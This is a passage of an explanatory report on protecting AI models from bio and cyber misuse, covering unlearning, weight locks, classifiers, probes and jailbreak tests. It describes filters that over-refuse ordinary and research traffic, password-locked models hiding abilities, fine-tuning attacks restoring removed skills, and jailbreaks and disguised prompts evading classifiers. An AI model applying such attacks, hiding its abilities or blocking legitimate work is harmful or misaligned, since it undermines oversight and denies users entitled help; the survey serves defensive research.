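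For each combination of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result. They counted a trial only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by no more than a tenth. Otherwise, an attack could appear to succeed by making the model comply with every request, even if the model was too damaged to give useful answers. In one trial without this limit, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 59% to 18%.

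Each answer to a harmful request received a score from 0 to 1, based on how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. TAR lowered the protected model's score under the worst attack by 0.12, but it also reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score before any attack from about 45% to about 18%. Some of that loss came from ignoring the required answer format, but most came from wrong answers. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, were no harder to attack.

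Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defenses themselves, with much the same results. Booster, one of the seven, cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weak attack that used at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. Booster could be useful to a company that fine-tunes hosted models for its customers, because the company can limit the number of steps and screen the data. People who download a model face no such limits, and against a full-strength attack, every version of Booster and TAR that the researchers tuned left the score at 0.82 or higher.

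Every defense in the comparison is designed to keep a model refusing harmful requests, not to remove its dangerous knowledge. TamperBench can also test models that lack this knowledge, but Hossain and colleagues left those tests for later work.

### Harmless stand-ins for a dangerous skill

In November 2026, Proud and Fram of the AI company Reflection published *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, which reported an attempt to actually remove abilities from a model. They wanted an edit that a developer could apply after a test had flagged a dangerous ability, that would withstand attempts to bring the ability back, and that would leave neighboring and unrelated skills intact. They worked on public models of up to 8 billion parameters, using geography, facts about film directors and the programming language Perl as stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. No method they tried met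 all three requirements.

The first problem with these experiments was that models could still recognize facts they no longer stated. Proud and Fram trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions, and both refused all 159 test questions. When given several candidate answers to judge, the two models picked the right one in 91% of the cases where it was listed, compared with 96% for the unaltered model.

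In practice an attacker would have gained nothing here, because the candidates came from a much smaller model, and a majority vote of that model's suggestions did slightly better overall than the altered models' choices. But the result shows that the facts were still in the weights, which would matter more for a subject that no small public model knows. Versions of the models edited with RMU behaved similarly. The deepest edits made the models much worse at completing a statement correctly, but the models still recognized the true answer every time. In all 24 versions, the editing also damaged other abilities more than Proud and Fram had allowed.

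Programming ability failed in a different way. The goal was to remove the model's skill in Perl while preserving its related skills in Python and Bash. When Proud and Fram applied RMU to all 36 layers, the share of Perl problems the model could solve fell from 94% to 46% over 367 training steps. It then dropped to 11% in the next six steps, so a developer trying to stop at the right moment would have had almost no warning.

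RMU often damaged neighboring skills before the developer would have wanted to stop. Three of five further runs, all with a stopping rule fixed beforehand, reduced Bash performance by more than the limit of ten percentage points before Perl performance had fallen far enough. Proud and Fram then added Bash to the material that RMU was supposed to protect, but all five new runs exceeded the Bash limit first.

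Editing a single layer did less damage. All five such runs reached the target of removing roughly half the model's original ability in Perl without exceeding any limit, though Proud and Fram chose the stopping points afterward, which makes that result easier to get. Fine-tuning on eight examples then restored at least half of what each model had lost.

### Edits that rounding erases

Small edits can also disappear when a developer saves the model. Training usually keeps each weight as a 32-bit number, but published models often use a 16-bit format called bf16, which holds only two or three significant digits. Saving a model in this format rounds each weight to the nearest value the format can store. Around 0.0123, for example, those values are about 0.00006 apart, so a change of less than 0.00003 has no effect on the saved weight. In general, rounding erases any change smaller than about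 0.2% to 0.4% of the weight, depending on where the weight lies between powers of two.

In Proud and Fram's early tests, two other unlearning methods had 2.3 to 7.2 times less effect on Perl in the saved copies than in the models during training. A more careful follow-up on removal was inconclusive, partly because one of its edits barely changed the model. The evidence is clearer for attacks. After the gentlest fine-tuning on eight examples, 82% of the recovered Perl ability disappeared when the model was evaluated in 16 bits instead of 32.

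This isn't a defense, because somewhat stronger fine-tuning kept almost all of its effect. But a developer that tests the training copy can misjudge both its own edit and an attack on it, so it should test the exact file it intends to publish.

### Looking for the right parameters first

A more precise approach is to find the parameters or internal features that store a fact and change only those. Proud and Fram tried four ways of doing this, and none clearly beat an untargeted edit. One reduced accuracy on film directors from 90% to between 66% and 70% before it began to damage neighboring facts. Another seemed to resist retraining, but so did several edits to features chosen at random, so the search for specific features may have contributed nothing.

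Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning can't yet justify an open release on its own. In their experiments, edits mild enough to spare neighboring subjects left the ability easy to restore, and stronger edits damaged those subjects. Their exact figures may not carry over to larger models or to virology, since many of them come from a few runs on small models. The general pattern is more credible because it agrees with what Deeb and Roger found using a different method. Proud and Fram suggest routing a subject into removable parameters during training, as GRAM does, but this doesn't help a developer whose model is already trained.

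### Moving knowledge into experts that can be deleted

Jin and colleagues, at Shanghai AI Laboratory, try to gather a trained model's dangerous knowledge into a part that can be removed. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models. In each layer of Qwen3.5, for example, a router picks 8 of 256 experts for every token. Knowledge of virology is spread across many of these experts and across the parts that all tokens share. REX adds new experts, moves as much of the dangerous knowledge as it can into them, and then deletes them.

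REX makes the new experts by copying existing ones. To choose which ones, the developer counts how often the router picks each expert for dangerous text and for ordinary text, and takes the difference. An expert that handles 12% of virology tokens and 1% of ordinary ones is more specialized than one that handles 30% and 28%, which is used heavily for both. In each layer, REX copies the eight experts with the largest difference. It also scales down the originals, by half in Qwen3.5's biology run, so that they compete less with their copies for virology text.

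Training then resumes on both kinds of text, with a rule similar to Selective Gradient Masking. Among the experts, dangerous text can update only the copies, and ordinary text can update only the originals. The originals also process ordinary text without the copies at this stage. With no more training on dangerous text, the originals gradually lose what they had learned about it.

The Qwen3.5 biology run differed from this description because Jin and colleagues set the copies' learning rate to zero. The copies learned nothing new and kept what they had inherited, so the separation must have come from weakening the originals and redirecting text to the copies.

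REX redirects the text by adding two penalties to the training objective. The first applies if the copies handle too little of the dangerous text or too much of the ordinary text. For Qwen3.5, the targets were at least 75% of the dangerous text and at most 2% of the ordinary text. The second applies whenever a copy comes close to displacing an original on an ordinary token. Across the three models Jin and colleagues tested, the copies' share of biology text rose from 17–27% to 65–76%.

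The developer can now delete the copies. Deletion alone lowered Qwen3.5's score on the biology part of WMDP only from 83.2% to 62.9%, so Jin and colleagues finish with a light round of RMU on the remaining experts, which lowered the score to 32.4%. The same round of RMU on the original model, without any copying or deleting, lowered it to 41.6%, so deletion helped, but RMU accounted for most of the reduction.

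When Jin and colleagues put the copies back into the cleaned model, its score rose from 32.4% to 80.8%. They take this as evidence that the copies store the knowledge. For much of the increase, it is at least as likely that the restored copies let virology text bypass the scrambled experts. A model that still scores 62.9% without the copies must hold a lot of biology elsewhere, and the RMU round changed experts in only three early layers. Either way, the vetted laboratory in the virology example would get a model almost as good as the original, from the same weights as the public version plus a few extra experts.

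### Whose fine-tuning the removal survives

Jin and colleagues got their most striking result when they then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, a standard form of post-training, with the life sciences left out. The table gives scores on the biology part of WMDP, including those for Intern-S2, another mixture-of-experts model.

| Model | Qwen3.5 before | Qwen3.5 after | Intern-S2 before | Intern-S2 after |
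|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% | 83.4% | 84.5% |
| RMU alone | 44.1% | 78.3% | 37.4% | 82.0% |
| REX, copies attached during fine-tuning and deleted afterward | 32.4% | 42.8% | 29.6% | 55.0% |
| REX, copies deleted before fine-tuning | 32.4% | 63.0% | 29.6% | 64.6% |

Even fine-tuning on text unrelated to biology reversed nearly all of RMU's effect in both models. The paper's abstract contrasts this with Qwen3.5's small rise under REX, from 32.4% to 42.8%, and presents REX as the only removal method whose effect lasts.

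But the 42.8% comes from the developer's own fine-tuning of the full model, before the final deletion. The copies were attached throughout, so the router could send them anything related to biology, and deleting them also removed whatever they had learned. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have these copies to attach.

The test in the last row is the closest to a downloader's situation. Jin and colleagues include it to show what each part of their method contributes. They deleted the copies first and then ran the same fine-tuning. Qwen3.5 rose to 63.0% and Intern-S2 to 64.6%, so harmless training undid about three-fifths of the removal in Qwen3.5 and two-thirds in Intern-S2. That is still better than RMU alone, but far from lasting removal.

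Even this test is only an approximation, because a developer would fine-tune the model before publishing it, and Jin and colleagues did not train the fine-tuned version any further. They also did not fine-tune any version on dangerous text, as O'Brien and colleagues had done with their filtered models. REX's resistance to a deliberate attack is therefore unknown.

The results depend on the model even when the developer does the fine-tuning. Intern-S2's score rose from 29.6% to 55.0%, regaining almost half of what REX had removed. The score of a third model, Gemma 4, rose less, from 33.6% to 41.3%. REX also worked well on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, where it lowered Qwen3.5's score from 57.6% to 28.2%, and the score stayed at about that level after the developer's fine-tuning.

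### What neighboring biology loses

Qwen3.5's overall MMLU score fell from 82.4% to 77.2% under REX. On the ten biology and health subjects, which make up 15% of the questions, it fell by 20 points, from 86.9% to 66.9%, while on all other subjects it fell by less than three points. The developer's fine-tuning raised the biology and health score only to 72.8%. Intern-S2 and Gemma 4 lost 20 points or more on the same subjects.

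That would be a serious problem for the hospital, which needs the model for medicine. RMU does much less damage. When Jin and colleagues applied only the cleaning round to Intern-S2, its biology and health score fell from 88.7% to 85.8%, compared with 68.2% under REX. They argue that RMU on its own suppresses answers to the dangerous questions and leaves the surrounding knowledge in place, whereas deletion removes both. If so, the damage to nearby subjects is partly a sign that REX actually removes knowledge. It also suggests that dangerous and useful biology share many experts, so REX can't yet produce a version that is both safe for the public and good for hospitals.

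REX's main advantage over GRAM is that it needs less training. Moving biology in Qwen3.5 took about 273 million tokens, a tiny fraction of a pretraining run. A developer can also apply REX after finding the problem.

### Locks inside the weights

Some researchers leave the knowledge in the model but train the model to use it only when unlocked, so that the same weights can serve both the public and vetted laboratories. The simplest way to unlock a model is with a password in the prompt. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to do their best when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't.

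Researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, so they could test whether a safety tester would be able to uncover it. This was easy, at least with good examples. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on one example was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Unlocking one ability could also unlock others, including some behind different passwords. These results are encouraging for safety testers, but they also mean that a password gives open weights almost no protection.

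Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SudoLM*, wanted a lock that people could use. They trained Llama models to refuse medical questions unless a secret key of ten random tokens came first. The models made the right choice at least 99.7% of the time. Liu and colleagues checked that the models rejected wrong keys but didn't test fine-tuning, which Greenblatt and colleagues had used to unlock their models without a key.

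*Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate version, in which the model writes down what permission a request needs, checks what the user has, and then answers or refuses. Authorized users lose very little. One Llama model scored 67.8% on WMDP for them, compared with 68.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the user's permissions are in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. The developer writes those instructions for a hosted model, but anyone who runs a downloaded model can write their own.

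Locks of this kind make more sense as a way of charging for hosted services. In *Locket*, He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) design one for companies that want customers to pay separately for features such as mathematics or coding. They reject password-locked models as too easy to get around and too hard to extend to many features and customers. Their system adds adapters that make the model refuse requests that use features the customer hasn't paid for, and attacks on it succeeded less than 5% of the time.

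### A key that rearranges the model

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a lock designed for published weights. The key is a list of swaps, each exchanging an attention head or a neuron in one layer with one in another layer. The model runs as an ordinary public model until someone with the key makes the swaps, which unlock additional abilities.

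Swapping parts of a normal model would break it, so this model has to be pretrained in both arrangements. The movable parts, about 5% of the parameters, are updated only when the model runs in its secret arrangement, so the public arrangement comes to rely on the other parameters. The developer then fine-tunes the movable parts on the restricted subject in the secret arrangement, with a penalty for any change in the public arrangement's behavior. Training both arrangements adds as little as 5% to the cost of pretraining.

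With the key, a model with 650 million parameters learned Spanish, while its public arrangement did not improve at Spanish. A smaller model memorized 400 invented biographies that it could recite only with the key. El Feghali and colleagues then gave a simulated attacker the weights and half of the biographies. After 100 rounds of fine-tuning on that half, the model still produced none of the rest and did no better than a model that had never seen them. Having most of the key is also of little use to an attacker, because accuracy stayed close to zero until more than 90% of its swaps were correct.

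The fine-tuning test closely resembles the test that unlearning failed in Deeb and Roger's experiments, so passing it is a good sign. But the model learned the biographies through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's results suggest that facts learned that way may be easier to hide than facts from pretraining. El Feghali and colleagues also found that a simple scan of the weights can partly identify the movable parts, though not how to rearrange them. They offer no proof of security, and their models are tiny. A developer also has to build in the lock before pretraining, so it would not help a developer who finds a danger in a finished model.

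### Why a lock is different from a deletion

A lock like this would suit the vetted laboratory well. It could download the same file as everyone else, run it on its own machines and unlock it with a key of about 13 kilobytes. The key's small size is also a weakness, because one careless or dishonest employee could email it to someone else, who could then unlock any copy of the model. The developer could not change the lock on copies that people had already downloaded.

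A real deletion also forces an attacker to teach the model the subject again. If the developer has only locked the knowledge, it is already on the attacker's computer, and they can spend years trying to reach it, perhaps by stealing the key or finding a weakness the designers missed. Like GRAM's modules, deleted experts can be stolen, but the public file doesn't contain what they held.

This advantage depends on how much the developer manages to delete. After REX removed the copied experts, Qwen3.5 still answered 62.9% of the biology questions correctly, and RMU hid most of the remaining knowledge. A large part of REX's protection is therefore closer to hiding knowledge than to deleting it, and the last row of the table shows ordinary fine-tuning beginning to undo that protection.

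## Tests of filters around hosted models

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can leave virology knowledge in the weights and rely on a post-hoc filter. The main threat is the jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject, because someone making a weapon needs correct answers to a long series of questions, and a beginner can't tell when an answer is wrong.

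### From a list of rules to a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds a filter against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a plain-English list of what to allow and what to block. In chemistry, for example, explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications are allowed, but acquiring restricted chemicals is blocked.

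A language model with no training in refusal then writes questions and answers for every category. Software translates and paraphrases them and adds known jailbreaks, so the filter learns to recognize the same request in many forms. Sharma and colleagues mix in harmless questions from contractors and fine-tune smaller or similar-sized language models on the whole collection. If a new danger appears, the developer can add it to the list and generate examples without waiting for real ones.

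One classifier reads the user's prompt. Another reads the answer while the model is still writing it, because chatbot users see the words as they appear. After each token, the second classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

### Two versions, two kinds of test

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of the filter and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total, though the estimate could be off by a third or more. They tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards.

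None of the 113 reports that testers submitted answered all ten questions. When Sharma and colleagues counted only answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, even the most successful tester got only six across all their attempts. Many of the partial successes came from long, rambling answers that exploited the scoring system. The test also exposed an ordinary software bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had signaled the system to stop.

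But this version of the filter refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version to block chemical weapons content and tested it with automated jailbreak attempts. Against a model trained to refuse, 86% of the attempts succeeded without the filter and fewer than 5% succeeded with it. The new filter refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

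The filter that withstood thousands of hours of human attack was unusable, and the usable one was tested only against automated attacks, though the two results are often quoted together.

Sharma and colleagues also argue that an imperfect filter can still prevent most misuse of a long procedure. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting all ten steps is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%. This assumes that success at each step is independent of success at the others. But a jailbreak that works on one question will often work on similar ones, and the attacker can look up some of the steps elsewhere, so the protection is probably much smaller.

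### Reading the question and the answer together

In the 2025 filters, the classifier for answers had no access to the prompt, so it could miss a disguised answer that made sense only alongside it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate prompt and answer classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier that checks both.

They also found that two such disguises reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. An attacker who gets past the filter this way therefore gets much less capable help. But the gap between the two results suggests that a better disguise might barely reduce accuracy.

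The exchange classifier took more compute to run, so Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier that needed little compute in front of it to screen all traffic and pass on only what looked suspicious. In the final version of Anthropic's system, this first stage is a probe, which reads the model's internal activity. OpenAI uses a similar system, with a fast first stage that only checks whether the content is about biology.

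The table compares the four systems. A serious hole is an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Filter | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious holes found | Attempts by testers | Holes per million attempts | Ordinary traffic blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
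| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The newest filter's clearest improvement is that it uses less computation. If the older design's overhead was close to the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the newest filter adds less than 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

The evidence on security is weaker. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest filter and found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. One discovery is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 28 per million, which would be worse than the 2025 design's rate. The models, questions and rewards also differed between tests.

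The improvement in refusals is also smaller than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, but when they measured the 2025 design themselves, it blocked only 0.073%.

### What a probe measures

A probe reads a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that RMU scrambles. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, giving a score for how harmful the conversation looks at each token. Cunningham and colleagues smooth the score by averaging it over 16 tokens during training:

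$$z_t = w \cdot h_t + b, \qquad \bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

Here *h*<sub>*t*</sub> is the list of numbers for token *t*, and *w* and *b* are the probe's learned parameters. Without smoothing, one odd word could stop a harmless answer.

The model has already computed *h*<sub>*t*</sub>, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

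Probes are hard to train because each example has one label for a whole conversation. Suppose two conversations open with the same question about growing cells, and only one moves on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe to rate the shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give the most weight to the tokens that the probe rates most likely to be harmful, so it can still rate the opening as harmless.

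The probe also makes different mistakes from a separate classifier, so combining them works better than combining two separate classifiers. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the decision depends on both scores. Because the probe isn't limited to black-box access, the impossibility proofs for filters that use little compute don't directly apply to it.

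### Google's probes and very long prompts

Google DeepMind has tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to filter because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that a probe on Gemini 2.5 Flash could perform nearly as well as a language model used as a classifier, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

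Long prompts were the main difficulty. A prompt can include hundreds of thousands of tokens of computer code with one harmful request somewhere inside it. If a probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, the harmless code outweighs the request. The simplest probe missed 99% of the attacks hidden this way. Using only the highest score causes false alarms instead, because the probe could make a mistake on any of the hundreds of thousands of tokens. One version that did this flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

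As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that takes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest of those averages. The table compares its error rates with those of the simplest probe and two language models.

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
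|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 33.9% |

A system that combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower overall error than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. It used the probe's result when the score was very high or very low and sent the remaining 8% or so of cases to Flash. Google now uses probes of this kind to protect Gemini.

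The worrying results are in the last column, which covers attacks that another language model had rewritten to look innocent. Every classifier in the table missed at least a fifth of them. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt.

The overall error also depends on how one chooses to weigh false alarms against missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. A company with hundreds of millions of users may have good commercial reasons for that weighting, but a government worried about cyberattacks might choose a very different one.

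### How many harmless requests a filter blocks

False alarms matter so much because harmful requests are rare. The number of harmless requests blocked for each harmful one caught is

$$\frac{f\,(1-p)}{r\,p}$$

where *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *r* is the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that it blocks.

Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful and the filter catches 90% of them. In a million requests, it catches nine of the ten harmful ones. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it also blocks 500 harmless requests, or about 56 for each harmful one caught. At 0.38%, it blocks about 420 for each one caught. Starting from the 0.05% rate, raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% lowers the ratio only from 56 to 51, while halving the false-positive rate lowers it to 28.

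The rate of one harmful request in 100,000 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the filter with a 0.05% false-positive rate would block more harmful requests than harmless ones.

An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked most often. If one request in 200 were about advanced biology and all the false alarms fell there, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean blocking 10% of those requests. Measurements suggest that false alarms are more common in some technical subjects. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in refusals on chemistry questions, and Kramár and colleagues' selected probe flagged harmless security questions about ten times as often as ordinary prompts.

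If 56 of every 57 flagged requests are innocent, a developer also cannot fairly ban an account over a single flag. It needs to find a pattern of suspicious requests or have a person review the case first.

### Government testers and the price of a jailbreak

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests companies' safeguards with its own specialists. It found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but also found that they are getting harder to discover in some subjects. The expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

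In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) gives the times as about ten minutes and seven hours. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took around five hours to find, while those for other harmful content took ten minutes. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than hosted ones. A model's general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much work each company puts into its defenses.

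AISI breaks every system it tests, while bounty programs run for a thousand hours without finding a universal jailbreak. This is probably because testers differ so much in skill and tools that hours of testing are a poor measure of a filter's strength. The bounty program for Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage filter also found no universal jailbreak, but expert testers outside the program found some with substantial effort and automated tools.

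The time experts need to break a defense may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software finds the jailbreaks, a defense that takes an expert seven hours to break will deter fewer people. The developer of a hosted model would still have a chance to notice the failed attempts.

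### One model under two names

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, are an example of one set of weights behind two sets of filters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong filters for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser filters, and organizations must apply to use it.

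When Fable's filter flags a request, a weaker model usually answers it. Requests about cybersecurity go to Claude Opus 4.8 and those about biology to Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. A false alarm is therefore much less annoying than it would be if the request were refused, and an attacker who gets past the filter gains only the difference in capability between the two models.

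The filters seem to reduce performance only slightly outside the restricted subjects. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an exercise from Anthropic's safety report that gives some idea of what the filters protect. Participants had 16 hours to work with Mythos 5.2 on a research problem. One of the problems concerned viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of the 16 people who worked on it said they couldn't have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the work that teams did with Opus 5.5. Although the model saved a lot of time, none of the reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

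### A cautious filter and its repair

Anthropic released the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026 with filters it had deliberately made too strict. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. The filters block many requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past them reaches only other harmless material.

Anthropic reported at launch that the filters activated in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure is much higher than 0.05% of requests, though a session can contain many requests. An outside bounty program found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, while AISI made progress toward one in a brief first test. Anthropic concluded in its safety report that breaking the cybersecurity filters was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

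Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people logged in, so it cut off access for everyone.

Anthropic says that every other model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what people could already do. The company has a clear interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, and others can repeat the test. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how many tasks they work on, how much effort an attack takes and how easily others could find the method. The jailbreak Amazon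 discovered would presumably score low on added capability.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. The fix took under three weeks and reached every user at once, which would not be possible for a model that people had already downloaded. The new classifier also raised more false alarms during routine programming.

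The biology filter improved more slowly. At launch, it sent nearly all biology questions to a weaker model. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a rewritten constitution and a retrained classifier that cut these diversions by about 85%. Hospitals could now ask Fable about lab results and other clinical matters. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

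### Who gets the looser filter

The vetted laboratory in the virology example therefore needs special access. Anthropic first gave a preview of Mythos to about 150 organizations in April 2026 through a program called Project Glasswing, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). Most were companies and groups that defend computer systems or maintain critical software.

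Anthropic now accepts applications to two programs, the Cyber Verification Program for security teams and the Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists and medical researchers. Vetting can also apply to one subject at a time. In June, Anthropic planned to let a small number of life scientists use Fable 5 with the biology filter off and the cybersecurity filter still on. GRAM would create this kind of capability profile inside the weights, whereas here the public version still has all the capabilities in its weights.

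In Anthropic's comparison, OpenAI's specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, scored 61% on a cybersecurity test and Mythos 5.2 scored 76%, though the two companies used different tasks.

It is less clear who gets turned away. Anthropic's programs are for organizations and professionals, so students and independent researchers probably find it difficult to qualify. Nationality has also mattered. When the US government began to relax its controls on June 26, it approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations first, so foreign laboratories had to wait, even those that handled dangerous material carefully.

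Vetting also shifts the risk to approved accounts. A dishonest employee at an approved laboratory, or a criminal who takes over its account, doesn't need a jailbreak. The developer can still see how an approved account is used and close it.

### Stolen weights and copied answers

Hosting gives no protection if someone steals the weights, because the thief gets the model without its filter. Since Fable and Mythos share their weights, a thief who took the public model would have the restricted one too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft as of December 2025, but a successful thief would have good reason to hide the theft.

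A rival can also distill much of a model's ability without access to its weights, by training its own model on the answers to a very large number of requests. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to distill Claude to train competing models in authoritarian countries. It worries that somebody could then release a model of nearly the same ability without the safeguards.

That is the company's own account, and the company also has a commercial reason to stop competitors from copying its product. Still, it took the problem seriously enough to give Fable 5 a classifier for distillation alongside those for weapons and hacking. Requests that the distillation classifier flags go to Opus 4.8, so the competitor learns from a weaker model.

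Distillation is hard for a filter to catch because each request may be innocent, such as a programming exercise or a mathematics problem. The evidence is in the pattern across many requests and accounts. But a rival can copy only the answers it receives. If the virology filter works, the rival's model won't learn advanced virology from Fable, although the rival could combine the copied reasoning skills with scientific papers from elsewhere.

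### What users give up

Monitoring makes a hosted model safer, but it also means the developer keeps records of what people ask. With Fable 5, Anthropic began storing all traffic for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and from people using the model through other companies' platforms. It says it uses the data only for safety, logs each time a person views it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. The stored data helps the company find attacks spread over many requests, which a filter checking each request separately could not recognize.

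For a hospital, data retention could mean leaving patient records on another company's servers for a month. As an alternative, Anthropic is developing automated checks on prompts and answers that stay in the customer's own systems. Until those checks are ready, some eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without any retention.

The developer also sets the price. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a task with two million input tokens and half a million output tokens costs $36. That is a fifth cheaper than the previous version, but customers had no say in the change and can't get the same model from another developer.

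A bigger risk is that the service may stop altogether. Customers who had built their work around Fable 5 lost access from June 12 until July 1 because of a dispute between the company and its government that didn't involve them. The hospital would have been better off during those weeks with a weaker model on its own machines.

Hosting can also interfere with research on the models themselves. Fable 5 launched with limits on requests about developing advanced language models, and users couldn't see when the limits applied. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, it apologized and told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible. Even a tiny share of traffic can include a large share of outside AI research, and researchers who don't know that a filter has changed the answers may publish conclusions that wrongly attribute its effects to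 the model.

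## How developers test a model before an open release, and what the law asks

Anthropic could repair Fable 5's filter after release, but a developer that publishes its model's weights has to find out beforehand what the model could do once someone removes its safeguards. For example, before releasing the virology model openly, the developer would need to test the most dangerous version that a downloader could make from it.

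### Testing a model without its refusals

Developers of open-weight models have usually tested the finished version, which refuses harmful requests. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models in any other state. At the research organization FAR.AI, they wrote software that strips out a model's refusals and measures the difference this makes. Their measure combines what the model knows with how willing it is to help:

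$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy on WMDP} \times \text{share of harmful requests answered}$$

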